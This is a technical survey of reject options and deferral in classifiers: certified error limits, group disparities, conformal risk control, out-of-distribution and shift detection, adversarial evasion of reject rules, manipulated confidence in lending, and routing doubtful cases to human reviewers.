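With 250 calibration images, a threshold qualified only if it accepted at least 171 of them without an error, or at least 220 with one error. One entropy threshold accepted 178 without an error, which gives an upper bound of 4.80% on the error rate. No threshold for the fusion qualified, because the fusion ranked more errors near the top. Among its 7,000 highest-ranked test images, 111 predictions were wrong, compared with 43 for entropy.

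Entropy's result was also partly luck. At those error rates, 175 accepted images would contain no errors about 34% of the time with entropy and 6% with the fusion. With most other samples of 250 images, entropy would probably have certified nothing either.

A larger calibration set makes the result depend less on chance. With 1,000 images, the entropy threshold accepted 846 with 15 errors, which gives an upper bound of 4.03% on the error rate. The fusion's threshold accepted 799 with 17 errors, which gives a bound of 4.62%. The remaining difference in coverage is about four percentage points, and another training run might change it.

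Even with 1,000 images, requiring proof that a threshold meets the 5% error limit reduced coverage by about nine percentage points. The certified entropy threshold had an error rate of 2.05% on the test images, far below the limit, while a more lenient threshold accepted 94% of them with an error rate of 4.45%. Some of the lost coverage comes from correcting for the many rules compared. An engineer with one score and one calibration set would have only 21 rules to correct for, and would need 118 accepted examples without an error to certify a threshold, instead of 171.

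### Groups that do worse than the average

The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. A hospital that replaces its scanner would need new calibration images.

Even with the same scanner, the limit applies only to the average over all accepted inputs. Suppose a system accepts 950 patients from a large group, with an error rate of 1%, and 50 from a small group, with an error rate of 40%. It makes about 30 errors in 1,000, or 3%, so it is well within a 5% limit even though the limit gives the small group almost no protection.

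Rejection can also widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which networks tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One of them, MultiNLI, tests whether a network can decide if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Networks learn to associate words such as "not" with contradiction. The researchers grouped the sentence pairs by their correct label and by whether they contained such words. When they rejected the half of the inputs with the lowest softmax confidence, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

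When a network was trained to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, rejecting more inputs lowered accuracy for the worst group, blond men. They made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women can assign high confidence to its wrong predictions about blond men and low confidence to its correct ones. A confidence threshold then rejects a larger share of the correct predictions than of the wrong ones. If the network is right about 40 of 100 blond men, and the threshold rejects 50 predictions, including 28 of the correct ones, then 12 of the remaining 50 are correct, and accuracy falls from 40% to 24%.

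Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups whose confidence has a roughly bell-shaped, symmetric distribution, counting confidence in wrong answers as negative. A stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if the classifier is right about more than half of the group, and lowers it if less than half. Average accuracy can rise even when one group's accuracy falls, so an engineer who looks only at the average won't notice the drop.

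The chest X-ray data show why this matters in medicine. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube. A network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be still undiagnosed.

Changing how the networks were trained helped more than adjusting the threshold would have. Jones and colleagues trained other networks to minimize the loss on whichever group was doing worst. These networks had similar accuracy across groups before any rejection, and rejecting more inputs then generally improved accuracy on the worst group too. The method requires group labels for the training examples but not for new inputs.

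An engineer could also certify each group separately, but small groups require a large random sample. Certifying a 5% limit for one group at one fixed threshold takes at least 59 accepted examples from that group. If the group makes up 2% of accepted inputs, a random sample would need about 2,950 accepted examples to include that many.

### A separate limit for each class

Two studies from autumn 2026 limit the error rate for each true class separately, such as ill and healthy patients, rather than the average error rate. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, September 2026) proposes training a network to meet both limits with as few rejections as possible. The network learns one region of inputs for each class. With a 5% limit, the "ill" region must contain at least 95% of ill patients, and the "healthy" region at least 95% of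 healthy ones. The system predicts a class when an input lies in only one region and rejects the input when it lies in both.

They tested this on simulated telescope data, where the task is to tell gamma rays from other particles. With both limits at 5%, the best version rejected 43% of the inputs, compared with 60% for an older method that thresholds estimated class probabilities. Its average error rates were 4.2% and 4.9%. On some other datasets, one of the two error rates was slightly above 5%. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that any excess over each limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples in the class.

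Kalan and colleagues also include rejected patients in the total when they calculate an error rate. Suppose a system sees 100 ill patients, rejects 90 and misdiagnoses 4 of the other 10. Its error rate by their definition is 4%, which is within the limit, but it misdiagnoses 40% of the ill patients it doesn't reject.

Rava and Gang instead divide by the number of accepted patients in each class, so the error rate in this example is 40%. Their method puts two thresholds on a single score. It predicts one class above the upper threshold and the other class below the lower one, and rejects everything in between. The method tests pairs of thresholds on a calibration set and selects one that passes. This pair keeps each class's error rate within its limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

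This method needs no correction for the number of threshold pairs. For each class, Rava and Gang construct one random sequence of right and wrong answers with an error rate exactly at the limit. They prove that no pair of thresholds that breaks the limit can look better on the calibration set than this sequence does at the same number of answers. The chance that at least one such pair passes the test is therefore no higher than the chance that the sequence ever passes, which they calculate exactly.

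The gain in coverage depends on the problem. In one simulation with 200 calibration examples, the two classes formed overlapping rings and both limits were 10%. The new method rejected 20% of inputs on average. Testing the pairs in a fixed order, as in *Learn then Test*, rejected 78%. Using a correction for the number of pairs tested raised this to 99.9%. In a simpler simulation, where a good order was easier to choose, the new method and the fixed order both rejected about 42%.

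An error limit for each class wouldn't necessarily protect the blond men in CelebA. The class "blond" consists mostly of women, so it could stay within its limit even if the network misclassified most of the men.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee, usually with higher coverage. It extends conformal prediction, the source of the p-values described earlier. The engineer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each example and chooses the least cautious setting $\lambda$ for which

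$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next input. With 1,000 calibration examples and a limit of 5%, their total loss can be as high as 49, an average of 4.9%, so the method leaves almost no margin below the limit.

The expected loss on a new input is then at most $\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so one calibration set may lead to an error rate of 6% if others lead to lower ones. This may be acceptable to a company that calibrates a hundred systems separately and cares about their combined errors. A clinic that will use one threshold for years has more reason to want 95% confidence that its threshold keeps errors below the limit.

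The proof also requires that the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong meets this condition, but selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, doesn't. If one of ten accepted predictions is wrong, rejecting a correct one raises selective risk from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses that sometimes rise.

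*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk. Accepted errors have a loss of 1, accepted correct predictions 0, and rejections $\alpha$, so the average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee now allows a small excess over $\alpha$, which depends on how far the threshold moves through the ranking when one calibration example is removed. If the score ranks errors well, the threshold should move very little.

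Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among accepted predictions. Repeatedly resampling the calibration set gave an estimated excess of 0.006. Without adjustment, accuracy was just below 90%, and tightening the limit by the estimated excess brought it just above. A *Learn then Test* threshold with 90% confidence was much more cautious, and its results varied more from one calibration set to another. Angelopoulos does not prove that the resampling estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

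## Unfamiliar inputs, changed conditions and deliberate manipulation

The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. An input at a distance of 1 from the predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class scores 3. So does an input at distances of 100 and 300, even though it may resemble nothing in the training data.

A distant input can have a high score only if the classes are far apart. When the input is much farther from the data than the classes are from each other, its distances to the two classes become nearly equal and the score approaches 1. In the earlier worked example, the filtered examples of both classes lie near the origin, no more than 4.5 apart. A new input at (100,100) is 139.3 from the nearest A example and 137.9 from the nearest B example, so a prediction of A scores 0.99 and a prediction of B scores 1.01.

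An input halfway between the two classes also scores about 1, so the trust score alone can't show that an input is unfamiliar. A threshold of 1.2 would reject (100,100), but only because the input looks ambiguous. The same threshold would accept a prediction of A at (6,−3). Neighbouring A examples are only 1 apart and this input is 5 from the nearest one, but it scores 1.7 because class B is 8.5 away.

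### Noise, clothing and digits

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested a network trained only on digits with pictures of clothing. It often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. Trust scores, however, were significantly lower for the clothing than for the digits. Images that a separate outlier detector flagged had an average trust score of 0.971, compared with 1.319 for the rest. The lower average fits the formula, which gives scores close to 1 for inputs far from every class. A threshold somewhat above 1 would reject many such inputs.

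The results of Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, were less consistent. They tested one network that had learned digits and another that had learned the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each score would accept with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones:

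| Network | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Uniform noise | 100% | 37.6% |
| Digits | Photographs | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Digits | Clothing | 23.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 89.4% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 47.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 46.5% | 50.1% |

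On the digit network, both scores failed completely to reject Gaussian noise, which is made of random pixel values drawn from a bell curve. However, the trust score ranked a digit above a noise image 82% of the time, while softmax confidence did so only 24% of the time. The trust score could reach 82% and still accept all the noise if the noise images had nearly identical scores, higher than those of about 18% of the digits. A stricter threshold would then reject the noise along with those digits. No reasonable threshold on softmax confidence would help, because confidence was usually higher for noise than for digits.

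The trust score otherwise outperformed softmax confidence on noise but was slightly worse on most of the real pictures, which are probably a more common problem in practice.

Aigrain and Detyniecki also found that the raw numbers $z_j$ were lower on average for unfamiliar images than for digits, a difference that softmax discards. They trained a small network on the raw numbers to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and it rejected all the Gaussian noise. However, its training data included examples of every kind of unfamiliar image in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle other kinds.

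### Using the distance itself

A score based on absolute distance separates (100,100) from the data, since the nearest example is 138 away. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to network features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They scaled each image's list of features to length 1, so that only its direction mattered, and measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training image of any class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so they needed no novel images to choose it.

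With a CIFAR-10 network and five collections of novel images, the distance score accepted 29% of the novel images on average, compared with 58% for softmax confidence. Training the network to draw images of the same class closer together reduced the 29% to 11%. Some collections were much harder to reject than others. Without this training, the distance score accepted 48% of a set of photographs of places.

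Computing a trust score already produces the distance to each class, so an engineer could keep the smallest distance as a second score, with its own threshold, and reject an input that fails either test. In the worked example, a distance limit of 3 would reject (6,−3), which passes the ratio test.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that distances between features measure whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from a new source. For example, a network that learned to tell cars from lorries may represent a tram just as it represents a lorry, in which case the tram's features won't look unusual. The paper adds that the best way to measure distance depends on what the novel inputs are like, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance.

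### When conditions change

When the environment changes, most inputs still belong to the same classes but look different, for example because a hospital has bought a different scanner or a camera lens has become dirty. This difference between the inputs a classifier receives in use and those it was trained and tested on is called a distribution shift.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets under several kinds of shift. Researchers had previously tended to test scores meant to detect novelty only on new classes, and scores meant to detect ordinary errors only on unchanged data. No other score consistently beat softmax confidence across all the datasets and shifts, where softmax confidence was either computed from one run of the network or averaged over many runs with randomly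 chosen units switched off.

They didn't test the trust score. The closest relative in the comparison is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average of a class, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where lower is better:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
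|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Damaged, for example by noise or blur | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

A network that has learned "tree" from maples, oaks, palms and pines might be shown a willow, an unseen variety. The willow's features may be unusual even when the network correctly answers "tree", and a distance score then rejects a correct prediction. This probably explains the large difference in the third row. The distance score did better on two of the three sets of new classes, where every prediction is wrong and rejecting unusual images is therefore correct.

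Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is. The usual 32-bit precision rounds a probability such as 0.99999999 to exactly 1, so many predictions tie at the maximum confidence. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, higher precision raised the error AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. That gain is far larger than CANARY's average gain on any network.

### When rejection stops helping

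Softmax confidence is the best available score under shift, but it isn't necessarily a good one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. Many of the models had been pretrained on such pictures. The researchers added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, and measured how much accuracy improved when the system rejected its least confident 10% of predictions.

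The benefit of rejecting predictions fell towards zero as the damage grew. For one model under cloud and three under sensor noise, it fell slightly below zero, so the rejected predictions were right more often than the accepted ones.

Part of this decline is simple arithmetic, because the earlier limit on selective accuracy, $a/c$, leaves less room for improvement when accuracy is low. On undamaged images, average accuracy was 84%, so a perfect score would have added 9.3 percentage points. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, and even a perfect score would have added only 1.7 points. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve allows a fairer comparison, since we can set it against the excess of a random score at the same accuracy:

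| Images | Accuracy | Excess area | Approximate excess of a random score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Heaviest motion blur | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Moderate cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

The ranking therefore got much worse, though on average it remained better than random. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that the gap between the ranking and a perfect one grows as the shift becomes more severe.

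A real system would normally use a fixed confidence threshold instead of rejecting a fixed 10% of images. The models stayed overconfident, and their calibration errors under the heaviest cloud ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. A threshold that kept errors below 5% on clear images could therefore accept many wrong predictions on cloudy ones. If confidence had fallen along with accuracy, the threshold would have rejected more images as the cloud thickened, and eventually nearly all of them. That would be appropriate because the heaviest simulated cloud covers almost the whole picture.

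Recalibrating on clear images with temperature scaling didn't help. The models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures still had a calibration error of 0.40 under moderate cloud. Combining five classifiers on top of the same features helped somewhat. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The models' ranking by calibration error on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so testing on clear images gave little indication of which model would stay well calibrated.

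Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of shift in the features instead of the confidence, for instance by measuring distances to training examples. They didn't test this. In their measurements, the features of models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures changed less when the images were damaged, and these models also tended to be more overconfident. A distance score may therefore be least able to detect shift in the models that most need it. Panopticon was an exception, because its features changed little but it was the least prone to confident errors on images whose features had shifted.

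These results come from simulated damage and from models with frozen features and a final layer trained for each task. Real changes of season or sensor may have milder effects. A more direct safeguard is to label a sample of images from the new conditions and measure the error rate among accepted predictions.

### Inputs altered to deceive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. Unlike ordinary damage, these changes can be designed to get past the reject rule, because an attacker can look for ones that also produce a high confidence score.

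Aigrain and Detyniecki tested each of their two networks on images altered by three standard attacks. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the trust score accepted between 0.3% and 99.7% of the altered ones, depending on the attack and the network. These attacks targeted only the network's prediction, but an attacker who knows that the system compares distances can target those distances too.

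Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested Papernot and McDaniel's method against an attacker who knew the network, the training data and the settings. The method looks for similar training examples at every layer of a network. The attack reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.8% to 17.4%. With the same limit on changes to each pixel, the attack from Papernot and McDaniel's own evaluation reduced accuracy only to 88.9%, so the method had seemed robust largely because that attack was weak.

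Rejecting every input for which the method's credibility score was below 0.1 removed 72% of the successful attacks, or 57% when the attacker could make larger changes to the digits. The same threshold reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.2%, counting rejections as errors. Sitawarin and Wagner hadn't designed their attack to raise credibility, so an attack that did could probably avoid rejection more often. They still considered credibility a more robust signal than softmax confidence.

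Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing that an image has been altered is closely linked to working out what it originally showed, even though noticing seems easier. Suppose a system correctly classifies an original photograph, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version in which no pixel has changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. We can use this system to build a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to 4 levels.

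Given an altered photograph, the new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the system accepts, and gives the system's answer for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original is among those images. Any image it finds is within 4 levels of the altered photograph, which is within 4 levels of the original. The image is therefore within 8 levels of the original, where every answer the system gives is correct. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels yields a detector robust to changes of 8.

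The search would take far too long to be a practical way to build a classifier, but Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector withstands changes of 8 levels on 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs, then there is a classifier that withstands changes of 4 levels on 90% of them. The best classifiers known at the time did so on about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests had completely broken many of these detectors.

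A slow classifier of this kind could conceivably exist even though nobody has built a fast one. Tramèr replies that the known obstacle to robust classifiers seems to be a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. The argument is weaker for systems that reject many inputs, because Tramèr counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error. A detector that rejects 40% of ordinary photographs therefore implies a classifier that is robust on at most 60% of them, which is much less surprising. So a reject option might still protect a user who can accept low coverage.

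Some attackers want the system to reject inputs. A 2023 study by Lorenz and colleagues showed that someone who tampers with the training data can make a system reject many inputs, which makes it less useful and leaves people with more work.

### Rejection as a pretext

A system's operator may also have a motive to misuse rejection. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but could attract regulators' attention by refusing them openly. The lender instead lowers the classifier's confidence for that group, declares their cases "uncertain" and sends them into a review so burdensome that many give up.

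To show that this is feasible, the researchers trained networks to be less confident about a chosen group while still predicting the right class. In one test on loan data, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The network's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after. Accuracy within the group also hardly changed, so an audit that checked only accuracy would not have detected the manipulation.

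Calibration reveals the change, because the network is now right much more often than its confidence implies. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 applicants. The lender has lowered the network's confidence to 0.6 for 20 of them, although the network is right about 19. For another 20, the unaltered confidence is 0.6, and the network is right about 12. The network is therefore right about 31 of the 40, or 77.5%, which is 17.5 percentage points above its stated confidence. Averaged over all 1,000 applicants, these 40 add only 0.7 points to the expected calibration error, so the proposed check measures calibration separately in each range of confidence.

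A dishonest lender could still show the auditor a different network that hasn't been manipulated, or invent the confidence values, and even an honest lender may not want to reveal its network. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to one network, which it can't change later. It then runs that network on the auditor's labelled examples and proves that the confidence values came from it. Finally, it proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit in every range, and the auditor learns only whether the network passed this test.

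The gap in the targeted range was 0.11 in the loan test and 0.09 in a similar test on predicting income, so a limit of 0.1 on those ranges would have caught only the first. The gap was much larger, at 0.33, for a network that estimated age from photographs when the targets were white men. A lender could lower confidence by less to escape detection, but it would then find it harder to separate its targets from other applicants.

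The check is fast for small networks and slow for large ones. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per example for the loan network. Rabanser and colleagues estimate that it would take 333 seconds per photograph for the age network, or almost four days for 1,000 photographs.

The auditor's examples must also include enough people from the targeted group, which is difficult if the auditor doesn't know whom the lender is targeting. And a network can fail the check without having been manipulated, since many networks are poorly calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of intent.

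A lender could pass the check and still treat a group unfairly. If it collects little data about some applicants, its network may be both less accurate and less confident about them. The network's confidence would then be calibrated, so the check would find nothing, even though the lender's choice caused the uncertainty. The check applies to probabilities, so it doesn't directly cover a system that rejects by trust score. An auditor would also have to examine that system's stored examples, because the scores depend on which ones the operator keeps.

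## Sending doubtful cases to human reviewers

A reject option improves a system's final answers only if whoever takes over the rejected cases does better on them than the classifier would have. Suppose a classifier keeps 80% of its inputs and gets 2% of those wrong, and would get 25% of the remaining inputs wrong. If it answered everything, its error rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25%, or 6.6%. With a reviewer, the error rate of the whole system is

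$$E = \varphi\, r + (1-\varphi)\, e$$

where $\varphi$ is the coverage, $r$ is the selective risk and $e$ is the reviewer's error rate on the rejected cases.

| Who decides the rejected 20% | Error rate on those cases | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 25% | 6.6% |
| A good reviewer | 10% | 3.6% |
| A weaker reviewer | 30% | 7.6% |

The selective risk is 2% in every row, so it doesn't reveal that the weaker reviewer makes the system worse. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases sent for review. A reviewer's usual accuracy is a poor guide to this, because cases that are hard for classifiers are often hard for people too. A radiologist who misreads 3% of all scans might misread 20% of those a classifier marks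 as doubtful.

Yu and colleagues tested the condition with a model that uses weather and river-flow measurements to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on 92.7% of days, and the system sent 44% of days to a simulated reviewer. A reviewer with 95% accuracy raised the system's accuracy to 93.6%, but one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. The model was already 93% accurate on the days sent for review, slightly more than on all days together, because the system chose days by how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it was. It treated missing a warm day as 100 times as bad as a review, so it sent the reviewer any prediction of "cool" with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong.

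With costs this unequal, accuracy is the wrong measure anyway, and the expected cost of a review has to include the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a day has a 5% chance of being too warm, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. The options then have these expected costs:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answer "cool" automatically | 5.00 |
| Answer "warm" automatically | 2.85 |
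| Ask a reviewer with 95% accuracy | 1.39 |
| Ask a reviewer with 70% accuracy | 3.36 |

Asking the weaker reviewer is better than answering "cool" but worse than raising the alarm without asking anyone. This fits the study's results with a 70% accurate reviewer, where the average daily cost was 1.56 even when the rule took the reviewer's accuracy into account. The cost averaged 0.60 under a fully automatic rule that only adjusted its cut-off between "cool" and "warm". An engineer should therefore compare review with the best automatic decision, which may differ from the model's current one.

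### Comparing the model with a particular expert

Deferral means passing a rejected case to a specific decision-maker whose errors also count. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to take that decision-maker into account. An ordinary reject option applies the same penalty to every rejection, whereas learning to defer uses the decision-maker's loss on that case. Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, for instance because the decision-maker is always right.

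Let $m$ be the expert's answer, $y$ the correct class and $c(x)$ the cost of the expert's time. The best rule is then

$$\text{defer } x \quad \text{if} \quad 1 - \max_k P(k \mid x) > P(m \ne y \mid x) + c(x)$$

The left side is the model's chance of error, as in Chow's rule. The right side replaces Chow's fixed rejection cost with the expert's chance of error plus the cost of asking.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even less reliable on these tumours, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Suppose the model would be wrong on 30% of them and the doctor on 40%, while on another kind of lesion the model would be wrong 8% of the time and the doctor 1%. A single threshold on the model's confidence can't handle both kinds of case because, ignoring the cost of the doctor's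 time, the system should keep the first at 70% confidence and defer the second at 92%.

The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. This is one reason an expert can do well on cases that are highly ambiguous from the model's inputs alone.

To apply the rule, the designer has to estimate which cases the expert is likely to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, assume a set of examples that each include the input, the correct class and the expert's answer. Such data can be hard to get. In many fields, the recorded "correct" class is itself an expert's judgement, so measuring the expert's errors requires independent evidence such as a biopsy. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. However, they tested their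 method on simulated decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate.

An audit may include too few cases of a particular kind to show whether the reviewer or the model is more accurate on them. If a reviewer gets 10 of 100 audited cases wrong, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 5% to 18%, which is enough to show that the reviewer is more accurate than a model that gets 25% of them wrong. If only 20 of the cases involve a rare disease and the reviewer gets 2 of those wrong, the interval for that disease runs from about 1% to 32%, so the reviewer could be better or worse than the model.

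The simplest way to use the data is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict how likely the expert is to be right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag mention the trust score as one possible measure of the classifier's confidence. A designer would have to convert the score to a probability before making the comparison, for instance with the isotonic regression mentioned earlier.

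Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier and the deferral rule together, by adding one output for "defer" to the usual outputs for the classes. If $p_y$ is the output for the correct class and $p_\perp$ is the output for deferral, the loss on an example is

$$L = -\ln p_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\, \ln p_\perp$$

The second term counts only when the expert was right, so training raises the deferral output on the kinds of input that the expert handles well. Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The expected loss is lowest when the two class outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and 0.3/1.8 = 0.17, and the deferral output is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The deferral output is the largest, so the system defers, as the rule requires when the expert's time is free. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss over all possible functions always leads to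 the optimal decision.

Joint training can also let the model specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with a majority group that the expert classifies perfectly and a minority group that a linear classifier can classify well. A linear classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and may not separate the classes in either. With joint training, the majority can go to the expert and the classifier's boundary can be fitted to the minority. Mozannar and Sontag expect this advantage to be greatest when data or model capacity is limited.

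### When review time is limited

Reviewers often can't handle every case that the rule would send them. For example, Mozannar and Sontag report that, as of 2020, Facebook and other platforms used an algorithm to filter content that was easy to recognize as inappropriate, and human moderators screened the rest.

If reviewers have time for only $k$ cases, the system should send the $k$ cases where review reduces expected loss the most, and fewer if review would not reduce it in some of those. The reduction is the expected loss from the model's answer minus the expected loss from a review. Suppose reviewers have time for one more case and there are two candidates. In the first, the model has a 45% chance of error and the reviewer 40%. In the second, the model has a 20% chance and the reviewer 2%. The model is less certain about the first, but the second is the better use of the reviewer's time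 because review lowers the chance of error by 18 percentage points instead of 5.

The system first sends reviewers the cases where review helps most, so each further review helps no more than the one before. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, show how quickly the benefit can shrink for a system that answers yes or no and sends every case between two thresholds to a person. They assume that reviewers are always right and that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Reviewing a case whose probability of "yes" is $p$ then prevents $\min(p, 1-p)$ errors on average, so the first cases to review are those closest to 0.5.

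Muric and Minton applied the method to their company's entity-resolution system, which decides whether two records describe the same thing. They estimated that the system could reach an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs, because the model was extremely confident about most of them. But they didn't know the correct answers for these pairs, so they calculated the F1 score from the model's own probabilities. If the model was overconfident, the real score was lower.

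A better confidence score can reduce the number of cases that people need to review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the systems had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and low-confidence answers went to review. Two of the language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed review for only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence levels better distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, with an error AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4.

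As a safety margin, the researchers set each threshold to reach 81% on one half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. With either model, choosing cases for review at random would have required reviewing nearly half of them to reach 81%. Choosing them by stated confidence therefore reduced the share of cases reviewed by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 8 or 9 for GPT-5.4.

These figures assume a reviewer who resolves 90% of cases correctly, whichever cases are sent. Under this assumption, no threshold could raise the system's accuracy above 90%, because the models were never more than 90% accurate on the answers that weren't sent for review. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the minimum reviewer success rate each system needed to qualify, which was 68% with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4. Nobody measured how well clinicians would do on the audits that were difficult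 for the models.

The amount of review also depends on how many distinct values the confidence score takes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five, and on the first half of the cases, the only threshold that met the target sent every case to review.

### Queues and tired reviewers

A fixed daily limit does not account for the order in which cases arrive. If ten cases are already waiting, one more adds to the delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that defers a language model's answer when the expected penalty for an error is higher than the penalty for the review plus the extra waiting it causes.

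Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 4, and each waiting case costs 1 per hour. A reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a case in any hour, so each case takes two hours on average. For the last case of the day, the added waiting costs 1 if the queue is empty and 21 if ten cases are ahead of it. Adding the cost of the review brings the totals to 5 and 25, so the system should defer the case if the classifier's chance of error is above 5% with an empty queue, or above 25% with ten cases waiting. Earlier in the day, the calculation must also account for the cases still to come.

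*Queue & AI* (2026) similarly concludes that as the queue grows, a case needs a higher risk of error to justify a reviewer's check. Checks lengthen the queue, so the review threshold and staffing affect each other, and a manager has to set them together.

Saketos and colleagues also deal with missing feedback, since their system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop deferring answers at that level and never detect that many later ones are wrong. To prevent this, the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, three correct answers out of three at some confidence level give an estimate of only about 1%, while 100 out of 100 give 88% and 300 out of 300 give 96%. The system therefore defers heavily at first and less as evidence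 accumulates.

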